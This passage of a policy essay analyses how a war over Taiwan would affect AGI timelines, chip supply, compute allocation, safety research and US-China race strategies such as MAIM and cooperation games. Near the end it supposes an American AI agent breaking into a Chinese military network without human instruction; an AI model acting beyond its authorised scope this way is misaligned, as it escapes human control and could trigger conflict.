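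These changes look small next to the disagreements over when AGI will arrive. If the chance of AGI were rising by ten percentage points a year, a 3-point reduction would delay the median date by about three months, and a 7-point reduction would delay it by eight or nine. FutureSearch's extra year would be a large allowance for a Taiwan war alone, but it also covers government intervention and trouble at the leading labs.

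The 70% from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* already combines the chance of war with the chance that the war causes a long enough delay, so it should be multiplied in directly, not entered into this formula as a 30% chance of war. In the illustrative case, a war cuts the chance of AGI by two-fifths, from 50% to 30%, so war would have to be 75% likely to cause a 30% chance of derailment (0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders must therefore have expected more wars, or more damaging ones, than Manifold's forecasters did, though their estimate also covered a longer period.

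### When war and AI progress affect each other

The formula uses the same probability of war in every future, so it is inaccurate if fast AI progress makes war more or less likely.

Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without a war, AGI arrives by the date in 80% of fast futures and 20% of slow ones, so the average is still 50%. A war still cuts each chance by two-fifths, and the overall chance of war is 37% in every row of the table.

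| Chance of war if AI is fast | Chance of war if AI is slow | Combined chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 37% | 43% |
| 54% | 20% | 41% |
| 20% | 54% | 45% |

The second row represents a closing window. War then happens mostly in the futures where AGI was otherwise most likely, so it lowers the forecast probability of AGI more. The third row could apply if a bigger American stake in Taiwan deterred Beijing.

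Even these strong links change the answer by only about two percentage points, but they make a bigger difference to forecasts that assume peace. In the second row, AGI arrives in only 42% of the futures that stay peaceful, because slow progress is more common among them, but it would arrive in 50% of all futures if war were impossible. A forecaster who writes "assuming no war" should say whether the forecast covers only the futures that stay peaceful or treats war as impossible.

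A war would also change AI policy. During the fighting, either government might recognise the importance of AGI and start a secret programme, which would raise B, or attack the other's data centres, which would lower it. An estimate of B based only on the loss of chips omits these effects.

### Counting the same war twice

A forecaster can also count the war twice by adjusting a forecast that already allows for it. FutureSearch's median of 2033 includes the possibility of an invasion of Taiwan, so moving it later for that reason would repeat the adjustment. In the example with a 37% chance of war, one adjustment lowers the chance of AGI from 50% to 43%, and a second lowers it to 36%.

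The safest starting point is a forecast that clearly assumes peace, such as the main chart in *Timelines Forecast*. The dates the AI Futures Project gave before August 2026 are harder to use, because its members had not agreed whether to include slowdowns like those a war could cause.

Past trends in AI compute include the effects of smaller disruptions, such as the pandemic chip shortage and several rounds of export controls, but not those of a war over Taiwan, because none has happened during the growth of modern AI. A forecaster who extends the trend and then subtracts for supply problems in general will count some of the smaller disruptions twice.

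The steps of a single calculation can also overlap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders first estimate the probability that industry will build enough chips, then the probability that war will derail AGI. If industry has built that many chips, the world has probably avoided a long war over Taiwan, which should make derailment less likely at the second step. They acknowledge that someone could order the steps differently. Either order works, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

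The same mistake can affect estimates of the risk of war itself. People who bet on whether China will invade Taiwan can consider anything they think matters, including AI, so Manifold's 37% may already include some risk from the AI race. Treating it as the baseline risk without AI, then adding more for AI, could count that risk twice.

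## What a war would do to frontier AI and AI safety

If a war closed Taiwan's fabs, deliveries of new chips would stop within days, but rebuilding the supply could take years. In the meantime, governments and AI companies would have to share out the chips they already had.

### The first weeks

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip production at 92% and TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90%. Bloomberg Economics, in an analysis published by Insurance Journal, puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors at only 62%. The loss of AI chips in a war would be closer to 92%, because even chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging.

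Memory could run short too. Only three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war would disrupt South Korea's ports.

Companies could run on stockpiled chips for a while. According to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, the confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months. AI developers probably couldn't last as long. CNAS (2026) reported in May that companies planning to add compute consistently named chip manufacturing as the bottleneck, and a company that can't get all the chips it wants is unlikely to have many spare.

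Existing data centres would keep running, but each developer would have to divide a fixed amount of compute between its customers and its research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading AI lab that normally spends half its compute on making models more capable, 5% on safety research and the rest on customers. In peacetime, new chips let all three grow. In a war, a lab that needed money would probably protect its customers' share first, especially if investors had lost confidence. Bloomberg Economics warns that a war could cause a market crash in the US because American markets depend so heavily on optimism about AI.

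The largest companies would cope best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single company may own 10–40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. Such a company could still carry out a very large training run by taking chips from other work. Smaller labs that rent their compute might lose it to customers who could pay more.

### Governments claim compute

Within months, governments would want much of this compute for themselves. The US military has already used AI in combat against Iran, as The Washington Times (2026) reported in April. Experts quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) said the Pentagon and other security agencies had little spare capacity to replace data centres lost in wartime. The agencies would probably turn to commercial data centres.

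Washington's main legal tool would be the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president make companies put national defence orders ahead of other business, as Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* explains. The Act also lets the president allocate scarce goods, a power that CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests might be more appropriate in an emergency than in ordinary times.

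An article in Lawfare argues that the government's legal position under these powers weakens as its demands go beyond priority access to existing products. By default, a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply. Washington could therefore claim data-centre time or priority use of an existing model more easily than order a lab to train a new one. But Congress could change the law quickly once a war had begun.

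A government could direct a lab without owning it, because officials who decide which projects get chips also decide which research continues. They might give the leading project its rivals' compute, as in the invasion simulation where pooling multiplied that project's compute by 2.5. That project could then speed up even while the rest of the industry stood still. Beijing would face fewer legal obstacles to pooling Chinese compute, but it would have much less of it.

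### How long rebuilding would take

Published estimates of the recovery time range from under two years to more than 20, largely because they measure different things. An expert quoted by Tom's Hardware gave the most alarming estimate for a small attack, warning that one well-placed missile could stop people from getting a new iPhone for three years.

| Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
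| 20 months | Other companies catching up with TSMC | A report cited in the LessWrong essay on war timelines |
| 3 years | Disruption after one well-placed missile | Expert quoted by Tom's Hardware |
| At least 3 years | Replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers, at a cost of $350 billion | Industry study cited by McCallion in 2022 |
| 3–5 years | Building one fab in normal conditions | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
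| 5–7 years | Developing a new process and reaching high volume | TSMC's chief executive, 2026 |
| About 15 years | World chip production staying at the level of the early 2000s | A 2022 estimate, made before TSMC's Arizona fab opened |
| At least 20 years | The United States becoming independent of Taiwan and China | Tom's Hardware |

Bloomberg Economics assumes the war would last a year to simplify its calculations, but it thinks a few months of fighting is plausible.

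AI could recover sooner than the chip industry as a whole, because governments could prioritize AI chips over chips for phones and cars at the surviving fabs. But few fabs would be available. Mickle reports that the United States is on track to spend $200 billion on chip plants through 2030 and would still have only about 10% of the world's production, counting all kinds of chips.

Rebuilding would also need TSMC's engineers. In an older report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason thought Taiwan was unlikely to be able to evacuate the most important of the company's roughly 73,000 staff, because it would have to hold out long enough and correctly identify the people nobody could replace. If the fabs were destroyed and most of the engineers were trapped, three to five years looks optimistic for restoring most of the AI chip supply.

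### Who gains in each case

How the conflict ends matters as much for AI as whether it happens.

| Case | Who gains relatively | Pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade of up to about three months | Neither country by much | Slows briefly |
| Blockade of a year or more | China, if its own fabs keep running | Slows a great deal, especially in the United States |
| Destroyed fabs | China at first, then probably the United States and its allies | Slows for years and may then rebound |
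| Settlement that gives China more chips | China | Stays fast, with the two countries closer together |

Most chips delayed by a short blockade would eventually arrive. China would lose little, since it had already lost most of its legal supply from Taiwan by December 2026. The United States would fall slightly behind its planned growth but would still have far more compute than China. The political effects could last longer, because companies and governments would know that another blockade could happen.

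A long blockade would help China more. Bloomberg Economics estimates that blocking access to Taiwan's chips would cut output of advanced electronics by 60%. In a full war, it estimates that output outside China would fall by 75%, while Chinese manufacturers would be short of 30% of their chips. China does better in this estimate partly because it makes many ordinary chips and would stop exporting them. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether China could make enough AI chips to catch up.

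Destroying the fabs would extend that advantage, but probably not permanently. The United States, South Korea and Japan could still buy the Dutch EUV machines that China cannot, and would have strong reason to build fabs with them. China would have to expand its own production before those fabs opened, while under sanctions and perhaps under attack.

A settlement could help China most. If Beijing used a blockade to bargain for chips, Washington might loosen its export controls to end the crisis. As an indication of the possible scale, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that the January 2026 rule on H200s could allow exports of up to a million chips, which would give Chinese labs about four times as much computing power as China's own AI chip production that year. Because TSMC's capacity is limited, a settlement that dropped the rule's protections for American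 customers could also leave them with fewer chips. But Beijing turned away many H200s in 2026, so it might not use all the access it won.

### Why algorithms would keep improving

Even if the total amount of compute suddenly stopped growing, researchers could still improve models through better algorithms, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with eight Nvidia H100 chips or fewer. A quarter needed a negligible number of calculations, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. On this evidence, even a country with few chips could continue much of its AI research.

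But Barnett counted only the compute behind published successes, which leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale. The requirements were also rising quickly. If they kept rising at the same rate, the typical innovation in 2028 would need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. A leading lab would still have far more than that, though it might have to divert some from military work or customers.

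Other research suggests that a freeze would hurt algorithms more. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers are limited mainly by compute for experiments. They write the rate of algorithmic progress as

rate of improvement in A = k × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, and k and λ are positive constants. The higher β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find.

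Suppose that algorithms had been getting 3.5 times as efficient every year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, and that β is 1. If E stopped growing, A would rise by the same amount each year instead of multiplying. Efficiency would increase 2.25-fold in the first year and take two years to reach the 3.5-fold gain that used to take one. The earlier examples, which assumed that American progress would halve, may therefore understate the slowdown from a long halt.

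This model leaves out AI that does AI research. If developers are short of good researchers rather than chips, automated researchers could keep progress much faster than it would otherwise be. They would still need chips, though, and would compete for them with every other use.

### A stock of unused ideas

Some algorithmic improvements increase efficiency much more when models are trained with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed past improvements from small models one at a time, and compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older neural network design at different scales. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the older design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Together, the many smaller improvements tested increased efficiency by less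 than a factor of 10.

During a long shortage, researchers might therefore find ideas that they couldn't fully use until more chips arrived. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this, which can be written as

C = T × min(A, T)

where C is AI capability, T is training compute, and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T.

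Suppose A and T are both 10 when the fabs close, so C is 100. Researchers raise A to 20 during the halt, but C stays at 100. When compute later doubles, C rises to 400. Without the wartime research, it would have reached 200.

The rebound could be smaller. The same study points out that researchers may have favoured ideas that need large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. In a shortage, they would look for ideas that worked on the chips they had, so more of the progress would come during the war and less afterwards.

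The United States has more installed compute, so it would get more from ideas that need scale, both during a halt and at the start of a recovery.

### Attacks on data centres

The installed chips could themselves become targets. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes damaged buildings, disrupted power and, in some cases, led to water damage from firefighting (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments.

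The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called them the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. It is less clear that Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site, according to an article from Georgia Tech.

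Another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai about a month later, and Iran declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets, according to *Data Center Warfare*, a June 2026 Modern War Institute article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College. Vogt and Kollars argue that data centres attract attackers because they are large, expensive and fixed in place, and depend on local power and water.

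The damage to Amazon's services was limited. Mike Chapple, a professor of information technology quoted by Chan, said Amazon can normally lose one data centre without much trouble because others take over. Amazon's sites were general cloud facilities, whereas companies are now planning much larger campuses for AI, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas. A training run that used most of such a site would be harder to move.

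Vogt and Kollars expect most American and Chinese data centres to be safe from all but the most aggressive attacks, because they are on home territory. Sites abroad are more exposed. They suggest that China might try to seize data centres in southern Taiwan, or press Malaysia to deny American companies access to those in Johor, near Singapore. Cyberattacks could reach the mainland of either country.

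If a war closed Taiwan's fabs, every data centre would become a more valuable target because its chips would be harder to replace. Amazon could order new servers after the Gulf strikes, but a lab that lost its AI chips during a war over Taiwan might wait years for replacements.

### How much time safety researchers would gain

A chip shortage would delay more powerful models and give safety researchers more time to study existing ones. In Gan's model, this could help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

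Drawing on the AI Futures Project's judgments, Gan roughly estimates that a lab using all its compute for safety research would halve the risk from a model of given capability about every 2.9 months. Six months would cut the risk to about a quarter. But a lab under pressure from generals and paying customers is unlikely to do that, and might cut even the 5% of compute it used for safety before the war.

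The war would also remove a major advantage of a planned pause. In Gan's preferred policy, a lab does only safety research at first and then repeats its original path of development. Its compute keeps growing while it waits, so after a year's delay, developing at the old speed takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the lab can spend much of the rest on safety. With Taiwan's fabs closed, its compute would not grow, so the lab would gain time but no extra compute for safety work.

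If chip supplies recovered, AI progress could rebound and offset some of the time gained. Years of unused ideas could suddenly become practical, and developers might produce much stronger models before anyone had checked whether safety methods developed during the war still worked on them.

Better algorithms would also make it harder to control AI by restricting chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the lowest rate, a dangerous model that took 9,000 chips to train at the start of a war would take 1,000 two years later. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a chip shortage, but more groups could still gain the ability to train such a model without buying new chips.

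### Secrecy, haste and the end of talks

In a war, governments would probably classify the most advanced AI work, so fewer outsiders could test models or report problems. Safety researchers might lose access to the systems they most needed to study. State control could ease competitive pressure if it combined the American labs into a single national project, though that project would still have to race China.

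Military commanders would want to use AI before it was fully tested, especially if they thought the enemy was doing so. Gan distinguishes the danger of creating a stronger model from the danger of operating an existing one. A chip shortage would postpone the first danger, but the second would continue and could grow if soldiers relied on models for decisions that civilian users would never have left to them.

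A settlement that gave China more chips would avoid some of these problems but make the AI race closer. Yadav and Reason suggest that Western developers might accept a higher risk of accidents if China seemed able to compete with them to build transformative AI.

Any war would also make it harder for the United States and China to build on their leaders' 2026 discussions of AI. Limits on AI would require each side to let the other inspect its data centres. Governments at war would treat their data centres as military secrets and might attack each other's.

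A crisis that stopped short of war could have the opposite effect. The Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into setting up a hotline and signing a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year. A brief blockade of Taiwan might lead to similar agreements on AI, but only if both governments saw AI as part of the danger they had just escaped.

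## Whether the risk of war is a reason not to race

If American haste in AI could frighten Beijing into a war, the United States has a reason to slow down. The argument is that racing makes Chinese leaders fear permanent defeat, that this fear makes them more willing to fight over Taiwan, and that the expected loss from a likelier war is bigger than the gain from reaching AGI sooner. In symbols, the last step is

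m × H > G

Here m is how much racing adds to the chance of war, H is the harm a war would do, and G is what the United States gains by racing instead of following its best alternative.

Delaney's odds, combined with a guess about how often Beijing would choose Taiwan as its target, gave the earlier estimate of about a 2% chance of an attack on Taiwan meant to stop American superintelligence. If racing accounts for all of that risk and a major war costs the world $10 trillion, the expected loss from racing is $200 billion. Four American companies announced more than three times that much AI spending for 2026 alone, so an expected loss of this size would probably not deter a government that expects AGI to transform its economy.

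Suppose a war over Taiwan had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in a nuclear exchange that did $1,000 trillion of damage, an invented figure equal to several years of the world's output. That would add 0.02 × 0.05 × $1,000 trillion, or $1 trillion, to the expected loss. Most of the expected loss would then come from a small chance of nuclear escalation, so people who disagree about that chance will disagree about racing even if they agree about Taiwan.

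How much the United States gains by racing depends on whether China would also slow down if it did. If both countries slowed down, the United States would lose time but could keep its lead. If it slowed down alone, China might overtake it.

### How much of the case against racing rests on Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues argue against racing in an October 2026 paper. They warn that the United States could lose the race, that racing could provoke a war, and that people could lose control of a superintelligence, which they think could be far worse than either of the other outcomes.

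They discuss Taiwan in only two sentences. They observe that a large share of advanced chips comes from an island whose disputed status already raises fears of conflict, and conclude that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. They do not estimate how much more likely.

This claim is about a crisis that escalates out of control, so it does not depend on the five beliefs behind a planned attack to stop AGI. Other parts of the paper suggest how this could happen. Military AI could leave leaders less time to decide, and a weaker country might hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. A secret cyberattack could also lead a government to enter a confrontation unaware that its own systems were compromised. But all these dangers come from military AI, which both countries could keep building even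 if they stopped racing to AGI.

The paper's conclusion would barely change if its two sentences on Taiwan were wrong, because the danger of losing control of AI would still support it. Someone who expects AI to stay under control has only the paper's other two dangers to consider, and Taiwan is a small part of one of them.

Rendall and colleagues cite several works for the Taiwan claim, including *America First Meets Safety First*, an April 2025 essay by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner. They also cite the essay for the more hopeful point that a country signals it wants to avoid a race by sharing its safety research.

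In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the danger of war grows with the strength of the case for racing. If the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, its rival has a strong reason to attack before that happens. Without that advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, there is much less reason to race.

That reasoning is sound, but it holds only if both governments believe in the decisive advantage. Many American officials do, while Chinese leaders mostly seem not to, so for now the United States could race without causing as much fear as Katzke and Futerman expect. That could change if Beijing comes to share Washington's view. Even if fear did lead to an attack, the most obvious targets would be the rival's data centres rather than Taiwan's fabs.

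### The case for a large American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A two-year lead, unlike a two-month one, would let a country spend a year on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and still be ahead. Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

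Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes the United States can reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and can then either intimidate Beijing or disarm it with acceptable losses. It also assumes that an American government would use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

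Despite these replies, Aschenbrenner has a point about safety, since a close race leaves nobody time to be careful. But a large American lead is also what would frighten Beijing most. China can tolerate being a few months behind because it expects to copy American advances. A lead large enough to give the United States time to be careful could end that expectation.

Speed could lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. Sarah Kreps, who thinks the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous one, argues in the Perry World House volume that faster development could improve stability. Suppose that racing adds 2% a year to the chance of war and AGI arrives in three years, for a total of about 6%. A slower pace that added 0.5% a year for eight years would total about 4%, but one that added 1% a year would total nearly 8%. Slowing down therefore has to reassure Beijing considerably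 to make up for the extra years. The danger may also continue after AGI arrives, since RAND's study of preventive attack found that states are more likely to fight to protect a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

Supporters of racing can also argue that slowing down would not change what Beijing wants. They are right about its aims, which are much older than the AI race, but a slowdown could affect its timing, which depends on whether Chinese leaders think they can wait. At present they seem to think they can, so a slowdown would do little to reduce fear now. Its main benefit would be to keep them from becoming afraid to wait later.

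A lead might also strengthen deterrence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was talking about cyberattacks, but better AI could also help American forces sink an invasion fleet. In the earlier worked example, cutting China's chance of victory from 50% to 40% lowered the score for attacking by 16 points. A lead with that effect makes war less likely as long as it lowers the value of waiting by less than 16 points.

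However, an AI race could frighten China before it strengthens the defence of Taiwan. Beijing can become afraid as soon as an American company announces a breakthrough, but the breakthrough does not help American commanders until someone has built, tested and deployed new weapons.

### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose restraining both countries without an agreement, through what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. Under MAIM, a country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covertly spoiling training runs and, if that fails, by physically damaging data centres. Knowing this, neither country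 tries. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation and want governments to make it more stable.

Delaney doubts that MAIM will slow AI by default. He estimates a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying this by the earlier odds, 70% that China would expect disempowerment and 60% that it would then act, gives about a 25% chance of a slowdown of at least six months.

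Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects the idea more firmly. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know for certain how close the other was to superintelligence, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. The first country to reach superintelligence might also be able to block an attack, so each has a reason to hurry. Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace in the Cold War, because it depends on a constant threat to strike first rather than on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

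Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that the first steps would be cyberattacks, which governments already carry out against each other. Delaney adds that small attacks could show Washington where Beijing's limits lie while there is still time to negotiate.

MAIM works only if each country can disable the other's AI. Delaney notes that someone who favoured MAIM would build data centres in remote places, where saboteurs would kill fewer people, and would stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. By the same logic, it would help to leave American chipmaking in Taiwan, where China can easily reach it. If Beijing adopted the doctrine, it might start by sabotaging TSMC. That could replace an invasion or start fighting that led to one.

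### Riding out the race

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, would instead reduce American vulnerability. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and build defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A rival would then gain less from attacking, and American leaders would have less reason to panic if they fell behind.

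For Taiwan, this would mean more packaging plants elsewhere and perhaps a reserve of AI chips. A reserve equal to three months of deliveries would cancel a three-month blockade's effect on American compute. It would be expensive, because AI chips become outdated quickly and companies that can't get enough of them would resent leaving any in a warehouse. But the reserve would lower D, the value to Beijing of denying Taiwan's chips to the United States, without threatening China. The defensive half of the strategy would lower Beijing's chance of victory if it included better defences for Taiwan.

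Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, also relies mainly on resilience, and adds formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes. Such a promise could cover data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia but would be much harder to extend to TSMC. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would be unlikely to promise a foreign government not to attack factories there.

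Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many uneven steps, which would give both countries time to adapt. Forecasts from November 2026 that superhuman AI researchers will arrive in 2027 make that assumption riskier. A reserve of chips would still help if progress were sudden, but trust between governments takes years to build.

### When cooperation pays

Neither resilience nor deterrence removes the temptation to go faster than the other country. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models that temptation. Two countries each choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them builds AGI and receives a benefit, A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the careful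 country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 25% and c is 10. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is careful | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
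| The United States accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets 10 or 20 more by accelerating, and the same is true for China. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, though they would get 60 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With these numbers the left side is 20. If c rises to 30, a country whose rival is careful gets 60 by being careful too and 50 by accelerating, so cooperation can last. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 30 by accelerating and 10 by being careful, so mutual racing can last as well.

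Trust decides which of these happens. If q is the chance that the rival is being careful, the payoffs imply that a country should be careful when

qc > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Each government has to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate if c is 30, but 20% is enough if c is 100. Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive if leaders take the shared dangers more seriously, if inspections raise q, if the winner shares more of the benefits, or if accelerating does less to improve a country's chance of being first.

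Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, which ends when one country builds AGI. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the steady returns from careful development then matter more. It gets harder as AGI approaches, which is a reason to seek a deal early. Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's models, a single round ends in mutual sabotage, and repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. But Root finds that adding the growing risks of misuse and misalignment could make cooperation possible.

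A war over Taiwan would partly count towards c, the shared cost in the RAND model, so taking the risk seriously should push both governments towards caution. But the model doesn't fully fit such a war. The shared cost comes only when AGI arrives, whereas an attack meant to stop AGI would come earlier. China would also choose whether to start the war, and might hope to gain Taiwan by it. Finally, the two countries are identical in the model, but the United States has about five times as much compute as China. A country that far ahead may think it has time to be careful, or it may race harder because it thinks it is about to win.

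### What the AI talks of 2026 have produced

The two governments resumed talks about AI after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to an official dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington had made no similar announcement when the think tank CSIS wrote *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Bessent instead talked about a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

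In September they went further, setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promising a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That may matter more for Taiwan than anything they agreed about AI, because it could help them contain a collision at sea. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that the meeting left both Taiwan and technology competition unresolved.

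An incident channel could also help in a Taiwan crisis. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network without human instruction, a quick warning might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as the start of an attack. But by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

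Bessent had said a week earlier that the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. According to the same report, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne. The agreement addresses the fear that machines will escalate a crisis faster than leaders can stop it, but Bessent described no way to check compliance. The two leaders still disagreed on wider rules, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

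None of the announced agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. They may make an accidental war less likely, but they do little to reduce the temptation to race.

### Measures that could lower the risk

Selling China more chips seems a poor way to keep the peace at the moment, because Beijing has been turning them away. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that chip controls hardly came up at the May summit, partly because Beijing had become less eager for relief from them.

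Assurances on Taiwan address the political dispute that causes most of the risk. The United States gives up little by repeating that it does not support independence, and doing so makes waiting more attractive to Beijing. Holding back weapons, however, could raise China's chance of victory. The Heritage Foundation (2026) expected Beijing to seek further delay of the $14 billion arms package. Delivering the weapons and keeping the old wording on independence would be safer.

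Reshoring would help whether or not the United States races, as long as it did not weaken American interest in defending the island.

The easiest change would be for American leaders to talk less about decisive victory. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a US government commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues think Washington alone is promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that China may feel forced to join if the idea takes hold. Quieter language would not hide American data centres from Chinese intelligence, but a president who keeps describing AI as a contest with one winner is needlessly telling Beijing that its window is closing.

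Verified limits on AI would do the most to reduce the fear of sudden defeat. They would also make Taiwan's fabs a less valuable target, since the United States could not use extra chips for forbidden training runs. But they are the hardest measure to achieve, because both governments would have to accept inspectors, and Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms could eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one favours MAIM, because it would keep a deal possible.

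Sharing safety research would be easier, because no government gains if its rival loses control of an AI. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A similar exchange on AI would not need inspectors and could continue while the two countries argued about chips.

Even a strict AI treaty would not settle the dispute over Taiwan's sovereignty or stop a Chinese leader who had decided to fight for unification.
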